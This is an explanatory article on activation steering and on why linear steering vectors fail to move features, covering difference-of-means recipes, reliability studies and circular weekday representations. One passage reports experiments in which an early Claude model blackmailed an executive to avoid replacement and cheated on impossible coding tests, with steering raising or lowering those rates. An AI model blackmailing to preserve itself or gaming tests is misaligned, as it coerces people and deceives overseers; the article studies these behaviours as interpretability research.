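# Nonlinear, multidimensional and distributed features, and what it means when linear activation steering fails to move them

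## What does adding a vector to a model's activations test?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally, without retraining it. Researchers use it to push models towards honesty or away from flattery, for example, and to study how models work. If adding a vector meant to represent positive sentiment makes the text more positive, the model probably represents sentiment in roughly the way the experimenter assumed when building the vector. If the text doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the concept or have it without using it, or the experimenter may have built a bad vector. The model may also encode the concept in a form that adding one vector cannot change.

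### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. Most steering research concerns transformers, which the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks, describes in some detail. A transformer turns each token into a vector (the embedding), updates that vector in a stack of blocks, and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary (the unembedding). Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP). Both take a linear projection of the current vector as input and add their output to that vector.

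That running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used as an early test bed for steering, an activation in the residual stream has 1,600 entries, and a twenty-token prompt produces twenty of these activations at every layer. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, whatever an experimenter adds at one layer becomes part of the input to later layers.

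### The steering recipe

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. In one example, they padded "Love" and "Hate" to the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

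The difference between a model's activations on two prompts reflects every way the prompts differ, including wording and length. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) averages this difference over many pairs of prompts, so that some of the incidental differences cancel. The resulting mean difference is now the usual steering vector.

1. Collect N contrasting pairs of texts. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), for example, each pair consists of one prompt followed by a response that shows the behaviour, and the same prompt followed by a response that does not.
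2. Run the model on both texts of each pair, record the activation h at a chosen layer and token position, and average the differences: v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).
3. Choose the layer and the token positions to alter, and a strength α.
4. Run the model on new prompts, replace h with h + αv at the chosen place, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it.
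5. Measure the behaviour and compare it with a run at α = 0.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two variants. One shifts selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The other replaces the mean of the differences with their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how frontier models come to respond in different ways, takes the vector from layer 40, so that half the network can still act on the change, and adds it at every token position. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between outputs comes from α alone. The study uses half of the 100 test items to build the vector and the other half to test it.

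When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, its effect rose until layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. They also tried single-token vectors for a range of other topics, all at the same strength, and every topic except "art" became more prominent in the text. Steering failed for "art" in the sense that adding the vector produced no measurable change of the intended kind in behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model had no concept of art.

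### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector makes sense if models encode concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving the activations along a direction adds more of the concept. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version from a weak one, a distinction it credits to Lewis Smith. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version holds that some are.

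One good counterexample would refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including days of the week, which lie on a circle. They class the circle as a nonlinear representation, but "multidimensional" is more exact, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. The weak version says only that some concepts are represented linearly, so it is almost impossible to refute. Its defender can always reply that a failing concept was not one of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to a specific feature, model, layer and dataset.

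Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering can work wherever linear structure holds approximately, even if it does not hold for every concept, layer or model. Likewise, if adding a vector for a concept at layer 20 has no effect, that is at most evidence against a linear encoding of that concept at that layer.

### Reading a concept and steering it

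A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a concept from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is there in linear form, but not whether the model uses it. Accuracy can also depend heavily on how the experimenter defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, which might have suggested a nonlinear encoding, but linear probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

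Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how reading a concept relates to steering it. Their argument starts at the very end of the network. Write λ for the final activation and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of the word y. The probability of y is then proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), and the log-odds between two words take a simple form:

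log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all point the same way, their common direction works as a probe for male versus female. Its dot product with λ gives the log-odds for each such pair, up to a positive factor. A steering vector must have a positive dot product with that direction and also a zero dot product with the directions of all concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as the choice between English and French. Adding it then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". The probe direction and the steering direction are generally different vectors. Park and colleagues computed the steering direction by multiplying the probe direction by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

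They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, and found a common direction for all of them except the relation between a thing and its parts. For the context "Long live the", the most probable next word was "king". As α rose from 0 to 0.4, "queen" became the most probable and "king" fell out of the top five.

These theorems cover only the last layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Most steering is done in the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues find that experiments report the strongest effects. In those layers, nothing guarantees that adding a vector can move a concept that a probe can detect.

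### What the addition assumes

Replacing h with h + αv assumes that one direction represents the concept, that the same shift suits every input, that the chosen place in the network is the right one, and that later layers respond to the change. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, describe the first two assumptions geometrically: linear steering treats activation space as flat and moves through it in straight lines. Even where a direction exists, a vector averaged over pairs of contrasting examples may describe the individual pairs badly, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links to weak steering.

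A little calculus shows what a null result can mean. Let m(h) be the quantity under measurement, for instance the log-odds of one answer over another, as a function of the activation at the chosen site. For small α,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α ∇m(h)·v.

The gradient ∇m(h) points in the direction in which m rises fastest. To first order, steering changes m by α times the dot product of this gradient and v. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the same dot product on image classifiers to measure how strongly the score for "zebra" responds to a push towards "striped". In Park and colleagues' setting the formula is exact, since the log-odds are linear in λ and the gradient is γ(queen) − γ(king) for every input. At earlier layers, the gradient depends on all the later layers and changes from input to input. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*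 (2026) likewise says that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

A product of zero can come from the vector. Any two sets of examples have a difference of means, whatever they have in common, and Kim and colleagues warn that even randomly chosen images yield a concept vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format, all of which end up in v. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, caught a vector doing exactly this. They built it from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and then reassigned the letters without touching the vector. With A now standing for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the vector still raised the score margin in favour of the old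 letters, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the margin in favour of the intended meaning fell by 0.33. Someone who scored only the meaning would have recorded failed steering, though the vector was having a large effect. (On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors did follow the meaning.)

Steering can also fail because of where the vector is added. Wurgaft and colleagues note that altering an activation changes behaviour only if the activation lies on the causal path from input to output. Researchers check this by patching, which means replacing all or part of an activation with its value from a run on another input and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. To patch only the part in a chosen subspace, they replace the activation h with h − Ph + Ph′, where h′ is the activation from the other run and P projects onto the subspace. Patching the whole activation transfers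 the concept however the model encodes it there, even if the encoding is curved. If that changes the answer but adding v does not, the site is probably suitable, and the failure more likely comes from v, α, or the assumption that a single direction is enough.

A steering vector's effect also depends on how later layers respond to it. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly later layers respond to different directions in three models of 7–8 billion parameters. Later layers barely amplify a push along "flat" directions, while a small push along "sharp" directions produces large and erratic changes. Sharp directions made up only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length but accounted for a disproportionate share of its effect on the generated text. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that a component with 15.4% of their vector's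 squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter-following effect. A vector's length is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and a vector that lies mostly along flat directions could represent the right concept and still appear to have no effect.

The first-order formula holds only for small pushes. At the strengths used in practice, the curvature of m also matters, and Azizi and colleagues cite earlier findings that α has a narrow useful range, beyond which the output degrades. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects, because a push that raises m on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest can have an average effect of zero.

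### Rival explanations for failed steering

When steering fails, at least seven explanations are open.

- The vector, site or strength is wrong. This is the dullest explanation and a common one, given that in work Azizi and colleagues cite the standard vector pushed the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.
- The concept is absent: the model does not compute it on these inputs.
- The concept is present but unused. A probe can read it, yet the behaviour under test does not depend on it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present but out of line with the model's output, and steering has no effect on them.
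- The concept is multidimensional. It needs two or more directions together, as a position on a circle needs two coordinates, and a single vector moves the activation along only one line. The directions still span a linear subspace.
- The effect depends on a combination of directions. If the output follows the product of two coordinates, a push along the first raises it when the second is positive and lowers it when the second is negative.
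- The encoding is distributed. Several layers, token positions or components carry the concept at once, and after a change at one site the others still hold the old value.
- The encoding is nonlinear, so that no linear subspace isolates the concept. A model might, for example, store a value in the magnitude of an activation and not in its direction.

More than one of these can be true of the same experiment. For example, a model might place the days of the week on a circle and keep copies of the result at several token positions, and the experimenter might also have built the vector from badly matched prompts.

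## How often does steering fail for ordinary reasons?

Steering fails so often that a null result alone is weak evidence of how a model encodes a concept. On multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes, the usual kind of steering vector moves the answer the wrong way on roughly a third of prompts. The main reliability studies don't sort failures by cause, so it's unclear how many come from a bad vector, a poorly chosen strength or an unusual encoding. But they show that steering can fail even when a concept has a usable direction.

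### Scattered examples

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests steering on 36 sets of questions, each about one trait or attitude. In the set on short-sightedness, for example, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For each set, Braun built a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 questions, each filled in once with each of its two answers. Braun then added the vector at α = 1 on 500 other questions and measured the change in m, the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour over the one that does not.

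Braun did this with seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. With every kind, m rose on average but fell on 29–43% of the questions. A fall in m doesn't necessarily change which answer the model picks. The share of questions on which m fell ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. In the six sets that steered best, m rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average but still fell on 9.5–22.5% of questions. In the six worst, m rose on about half the questions and fell on the rest. A vector with no systematic effect would produce the same split, so "backfiring" is too strong a word for those sets.

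Disagreement between the pairs predicted steering failure. If the individual differences Δᵢ point in many directions, they partly cancel, and their mean v is short. The average length of the Δᵢ was about 2 times the length of v in the sets that steered best, and more than 4 times in the worst sets. If all the differences had the same length |Δ|, their average cosine with v would be |v|/|Δ|, so a ratio of 2 corresponds roughly to an angle of 60°, and a ratio of 4 to 75°. Even in the best sets, then, the typical difference pointed well away from v. Too little data was not the problem, since for most sets a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

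Braun also projected the activations onto v and measured how well the two groups separated:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)).

A high d′ means that the activations with and without the behaviour form two distinct clusters along v. Sets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

The scatter doesn't establish Braun's conclusion that steering fails where the model encodes the behaviour nonlinearly. Suppose that every difference has the form Δᵢ = b ± t, where b is a consistent direction for the behaviour and t is the difference between the answer letters A and B, at right angles to b. If the answer showing the behaviour is A half the time and B half the time, t cancels and v equals b. But if t is four times as long as b, each Δᵢ is about 4.1 times as long as v. Braun would see the ratio of a set that steers badly, even though the behaviour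 is exactly linear and v has recovered its direction. If the answer showing the behaviour is A more often than B, part of t stays in v and makes steering worse, again without any nonlinearity.

When Braun replaced the filled-in answer with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed far better, and for most sets ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the full vector. Although agreement between pairs predicts which behaviours can be steered, these vectors steered no better than the others. The test questions kept the format of the filled-in prompts, which may have put the new vectors at a disadvantage.

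Sets that steered badly with one kind of prompt usually steered badly with the others, even when the vectors were nearly perpendicular. Braun takes this as evidence that the problem is in how the model represents the behaviour, but it could equally be in the questions, which stayed the same throughout. Within a set, the questions on which steering had the opposite effect often changed with the kind of prompt, so a failure on a single question may be due more to the vector than to the concept.

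Braun found another direction that completely separated the two groups, even in a set that steered badly. This isn't evidence for a linear encoding, because Braun fitted the direction to the same 1,000 activations that it separated. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a wider range of predictors on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the average m against α. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

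SNR = |v|² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻),

which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the differences, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. If complicated geometry were the main cause of failure, a higher dimension should go with worse steering. The correlation was weak and slightly positive, at 0.16 to 0.39, and it shrank to 0.07 across all models once they controlled for layer. This is only a crude test, since the cloud reflects everything that varies between prompts and not just the concept.

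Their simulation bears more directly on the cause. They generated artificial activations of the form

x = c·v₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ,

where v₀ is the true direction of the concept, c follows a different distribution in the positive and negative examples, and a random handful of other directions vᵢ supply noise. The concept is linear by construction. The difference of means nevertheless recovered v₀ well in some runs and badly in others, and SNR tracked the quality of the recovery with a rank correlation of 0.91. A low SNR may therefore mean that a good direction exists and the experimenter has missed it. A simulation that assumes linearity can't show that this is what happens in real models, but it does show that the statistics of failed steering don't require a nonlinear encoding.

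### A small part of the vector can spoil the rest

The curvature analysis by Azizi and colleagues, which distinguished sharp from flat directions, suggests a different way for a vector to go wrong. They measured the model's failure to show the behaviour with a loss L(v), the average of −log p(target token) over a set of prompts when v is added. The target is a word that would begin the wanted response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. If u is a small change to the vector, then

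L(v + u) ≈ L(v) + ∇L·u + ½ uᵀHu.

H is the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to v. Its eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which the loss curves most, and those with the smallest are the flat ones. Azizi and colleagues estimated both from 12 prompts per task. They also showed that the main part of H has the form

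α² E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J],

where J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation and p contains the next-token probabilities. The sharp directions thus depend mostly on the later layers, and much less on what the experimenter is trying to steer.

They then reduced each difference-of-means vector to its component along the 15 sharpest directions and steered with that component in 36 combinations of model, task and layer. They counted a reversal whenever the unwanted token ended up more probable than the wanted one, even if it already was before steering. By that count, steering reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs in every combination. Random vectors scored 60–86% on the same measure in most combinations, so much of the reversal has nothing to do with sharpness.

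The repairs are stronger evidence. On a toxicity task at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary vector left the wanted token 0.010 less probable than the unwanted one. After Azizi and colleagues kept only the vector's flat component and restored its original length, the wanted token was 0.390 more probable. For longer generated text, they removed only the sharp component, and the corrected vector beat the ordinary one in all 25 conditions they tried. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. The ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusal cut this to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, while the corrected vector raised it to between 88% and 98%.

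The corrected vector is still one fixed vector, added at the same layer. Moving the behaviour in these cases did not require a curve or several directions, even though the standard method had moved it the wrong way.

### Too little strength, or too much

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how behaviour responds to α. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a psychopath, and put up to 128 answered examples in the prompt to draw out the persona. If p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona and N is the number of examples, their model is

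log [p / (1 − p)] = aα + b + γN^(1−δ),

with a, b, γ and δ fitted to the data. Steering and examples both add to the log-odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as either increases. On strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour.

The S-shape means that the same push can look large or negligible depending on where the model starts. The slope of the curve is

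dp/dα = a·p(1 − p),

which is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero at both ends. A push that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%. It raises 1% to only 2.7%, and 99% to 99.6%. Someone who generated 50 responses and counted how many showed the behaviour would probably miss either of those last two changes, though the vector was working just as well. Bigelow and colleagues ran into this ceiling themselves: with many examples in the prompt, the persona was near its maximum at every strength. Measuring log-odds avoids much of the problem, and so does choosing prompts on which the model is undecided.

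Very large strengths cause a different problem. The S-curve held for α between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two others. Well beyond those ranges, the answers drifted to chance (50%), even with long prompts. An experimenter who tried only one very large α could therefore miss an effect that a smaller α would have shown. They could also mistake random answers for successful steering, for example if a huge vector scrambled the model's answers and so raised the rate of the persona's answer from 10% to 50%.

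Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the persona nonlinearly, that their method may have been at fault, or that the model may have no distinct representation of the behaviour. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Steering at very low strength can fail because of activation plateaus, regions in which small changes to an activation have almost no effect on what comes later. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found such regions and showed that the output responds strongly to changes at their boundaries. The regions become better defined with more training and in larger models. Similar prompts tend to fall within the same region, and activations from one region lead to similar next-token predictions.

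*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the output shifts abruptly, almost like a step, once the change to an activation passes a certain length. That length depends on the direction of the change. Plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output, surround the activations that the model produces, but not random points drawn from a distribution with similar statistics. One proposed explanation is that the model corrects small errors. It stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so they interfere with one another, and ignoring small deviations would keep that interference from building up.

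On a plateau, the gradient is nearly zero, so the first-order formula α∇m(h)·v gives nearly zero for every direction v. This result can't show whether v is the right direction. A larger α may move the activation over the plateau's boundary and change the output completely.

Bigelow and colleagues found a smooth curve while others found steps, but their curve averages over many prompts. If each prompt has its own threshold, the share of prompts that have crossed their thresholds will rise smoothly with α even if each response changes abruptly.

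### Concepts that steer well

Researchers can move many concepts by adding a single vector. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text from the resulting vectors.

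To test whether the vectors affect preferences, they had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into chess-style Elo scores. They then steered only on the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well activation along each vector had predicted the model's preferences without steering (r = 0.85).

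The vectors also changed more complicated behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. The final version recognises the test too readily to be useful here. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of a residual-stream activation, raised the early version's rate to 72%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%.

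The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it, in both cases at 10% of the typical length. A vector that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects when added and subtracted.

Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 35 emotions for the preference test to cover a range of positive and negative associations, so their results don't give a success rate for all 171 emotions. But they do show that a concept as broad as desperation can have a direction that works across quite different tasks.

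Even here, adding the "angry" vector increased blackmail only up to a strength of 2.5% and then reduced it. At 10%, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat, which the scoring did not count as blackmail. A researcher who tested only the highest strength and looked only at the score would have underestimated the vector's effect on behaviour.

### Controls before geometry

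Most of these failures take little work to check for, and a null result is hard to interpret without those checks. Five controls cover the main possibilities.

1. Vary the strength over a wide range, in both directions. The range should start low enough to catch effects that vanish at high α and continue until the output visibly degrades. If the output never changes at all, the experiment may not have left the plateau. Stating α as a fraction of the typical activation length, as Sofroniew and colleagues do, makes strengths comparable between layers and models.

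2. Vary the layer. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one layer or a few, and had no clear effect elsewhere. They ran a small search for the best layer before the main experiment. A null at one arbitrary layer is what one should expect for most concepts.

3. Steer a concept that reliably works, using the same model, prompts, recipe and scoring. Sentiment is a reasonable choice. If it fails too, the fault is probably in the set-up. The comparison is fairest if the model shows both behaviours about equally often without steering, since otherwise a ceiling could hide one and not the other.

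4. Add random vectors of the same length as v. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, so it shows what a push of that size does regardless of meaning. If v changes the measured behaviour no more than random vectors do, any effect it has is probably general disruption. The reversal rates that Azizi and colleagues obtained with random vectors show how misleading a score can be without this baseline.

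5. Report the change in m for each input as well as the mean, since opposite effects can cancel. If the inputs split between rises and falls, the experimenter should rebuild the vector from differently worded prompts and see whether the same inputs still move the wrong way. In Braun's data they often did not, which points to the vector. A split that survives new vectors, and that follows some identifiable property of the inputs, is a better reason to suspect that one direction is not enough.

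## What makes a feature multidimensional, and what makes it nonlinear?

A model that represents the day of the week needs seven values arranged so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. On a line, the two ends of the week would be far apart. A circle keeps them adjacent but takes up two dimensions. That makes the feature multidimensional but not nonlinear, and linear tools that handle both directions at once can still read or replace the day.

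### When two coordinates make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a d-dimensional feature as a function f that assigns d numbers to each input in some set. The feature is active on those inputs. This alone would let anyone glue two unrelated one-dimensional features together and call the result two-dimensional, so Engels and colleagues also ask whether the feature comes apart. They call f reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn it into two parts,

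Rf + c = (a, b),

whose joint distribution p(a, b) meets at least one of two conditions.

- It is separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that knowing a gives no information about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names, which would count as two features.
- It is a mixture: p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. On a fraction w of the inputs, b is stuck at zero and only a varies, while the other inputs lie elsewhere. An example is dog breeds with one axis per breed, where only one axis is ever in use.

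If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, whichever way the axes are rotated, and no line contains more than two of the points. A round Gaussian cloud is also two-dimensional, but its coordinates are independent, so it is reducible.

Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test, and Engels and colleagues use two scores instead. The separability index is

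S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information (how much a reveals about b) and the minimum runs over all rotations. A high S means that no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. It finds the narrow band that catches the largest share of the points, and a high value suggests a mixture. They set ε to 0.1.

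These definitions lead to a revised picture of a whole activation. The older superposition hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of many one-dimensional features, most of them zero on any given input, each multiplied by its own direction. The multidimensional version is

h(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ(t),

where t is the input, each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with a few dimensions, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's own subspace. Any two of these subspaces are nearly perpendicular, which lets the model fit in far more features than it has dimensions. If every Vᵢ has a single column, the formula reduces to the older hypothesis.

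### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Two dictionary vectors could span a circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on the circle. Training penalises active vectors, so the autoencoder tends to learn many vectors spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so a clustering algorithm can group them.

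1. Group the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only the vectors in that group, and drop any activation on which none of them is active.
3. Project the result onto pairs of principal components, then inspect the plots or compute S and M.

In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters. They found days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by S(1 − M). Layer 8 of Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

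The plots leave out the first principal component, which usually measured how strongly the feature was present. The circle grew with that strength, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone.

They inspected about 2,000 of Mistral's roughly 2,700 clusters by hand and found no other obviously irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the clustering. Until someone finds more of them, a circular representation is a plausible explanation for failed steering of a calendar concept but a speculative one for a concept like honesty.

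### Linear but not one-dimensional

Engels and colleagues added a footnote to clear up confusion about their paper's title, which uses "linear" in the narrow sense of one-dimensional. The circles are linear in the broader sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but that subspace has more than one dimension, so they are non-linear in the title's sense.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes being one-dimensional from being linear and argues that being one-dimensional matters less. In what Olah calls a mathematically linear representation, features combine by addition, and multiplying a feature's vector by a larger number makes the feature more intense. A feature represented on a circle needs two dimensions but can still meet both conditions. Olah argues that most interpretability methods would need little change if some features were multidimensional,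 but that researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights if addition and scaling failed.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the same idea as

h(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x),

where the sum runs over the features present in the input x. The number ρ_f gives the strength of feature f, and the unit vector v_f, which stays within the feature's subspace, gives its value. For a one-dimensional feature, v_f is always the same. For the day of the week, it turns as the day changes.

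Each day thus has its own direction from the centre of the circle, so a linear probe or steering vector for "Tuesday" can work well. Success with a single vector therefore doesn't show that the underlying feature is one-dimensional. If a network instead stored the day in the length of a vector, scaling the vector would change which day it represented, not how strongly it is represented, and the encoding would be nonlinear.

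A curved encoding isn't necessarily nonlinear either. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters since the last line break. Linear regression on the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Those six dimensions still form a linear subspace, and replacing only the part of the activation inside it was enough to change where the model broke the line.

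Gurnee and colleagues explain the twists as a compromise between using a single dimension, which would not keep 150 values distinct enough, and using 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much space. Modell and colleagues found similar bends in Mistral's loops for days and months, which extend into a third dimension not visible in the usual two-dimensional plots. They suggest that the extra dimensions let later layers compute more functions of the value by linear projection. On a flat circle, a straight line can separate Tuesday from the other days, or the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. If a linear probe confined to that plane fails on such a grouping, the cause may be a missing dimension rather than a nonlinear encoding.

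### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Seven points on a circle could be one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie in the same plane. Anthropic's note proposes continuity as a way to tell which. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it would make sense to treat the circle as one feature.

Engels and colleagues tried this on layer 30 of Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version moved towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran a larger test on Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times and all seven days. The shifts went the same way but never exceeded 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much.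 The model did represent the hour clearly, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

Gupta and colleagues then looked at 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in the name of a day. The activations formed seven clusters, one for each day, with empty gaps between them. This is good evidence that, at least for these tokens, the weekday circle consists of seven separate states. The finding doesn't extend to every circle, since Engels and colleagues found "winter" in a gap in one of Mistral's circles.

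The empty gaps between the days also weaken the claim that the circle is irreducible. Read strictly, the definition of a mixture includes any seven exact points in a plane, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the inputs and misses the rest. Engels and colleagues' scores avoid this all-or-nothing classification, and they acknowledge that a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index. Counting one feature or seven makes little difference for steering, because the effect of adding a vector depends on the days' positions, which are the same either way.

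### Where circles come from

The circles may have a simple origin in how often words appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived them for word embeddings, which are models that learn a single vector per word from co-occurrence alone. Such models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a table with entries

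M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j),

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is how often i and j appear near each other. The entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that for months, M_ij depends only on the number of months between i and j. Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, so the vector for month m is proportional to

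[a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …].

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add the ripples. The amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on come from the Fourier transform of the co-occurrence pattern. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, a₁ is the largest, so the circle dominates. Historical years don't wrap around, so by the same argument they form an open curve.

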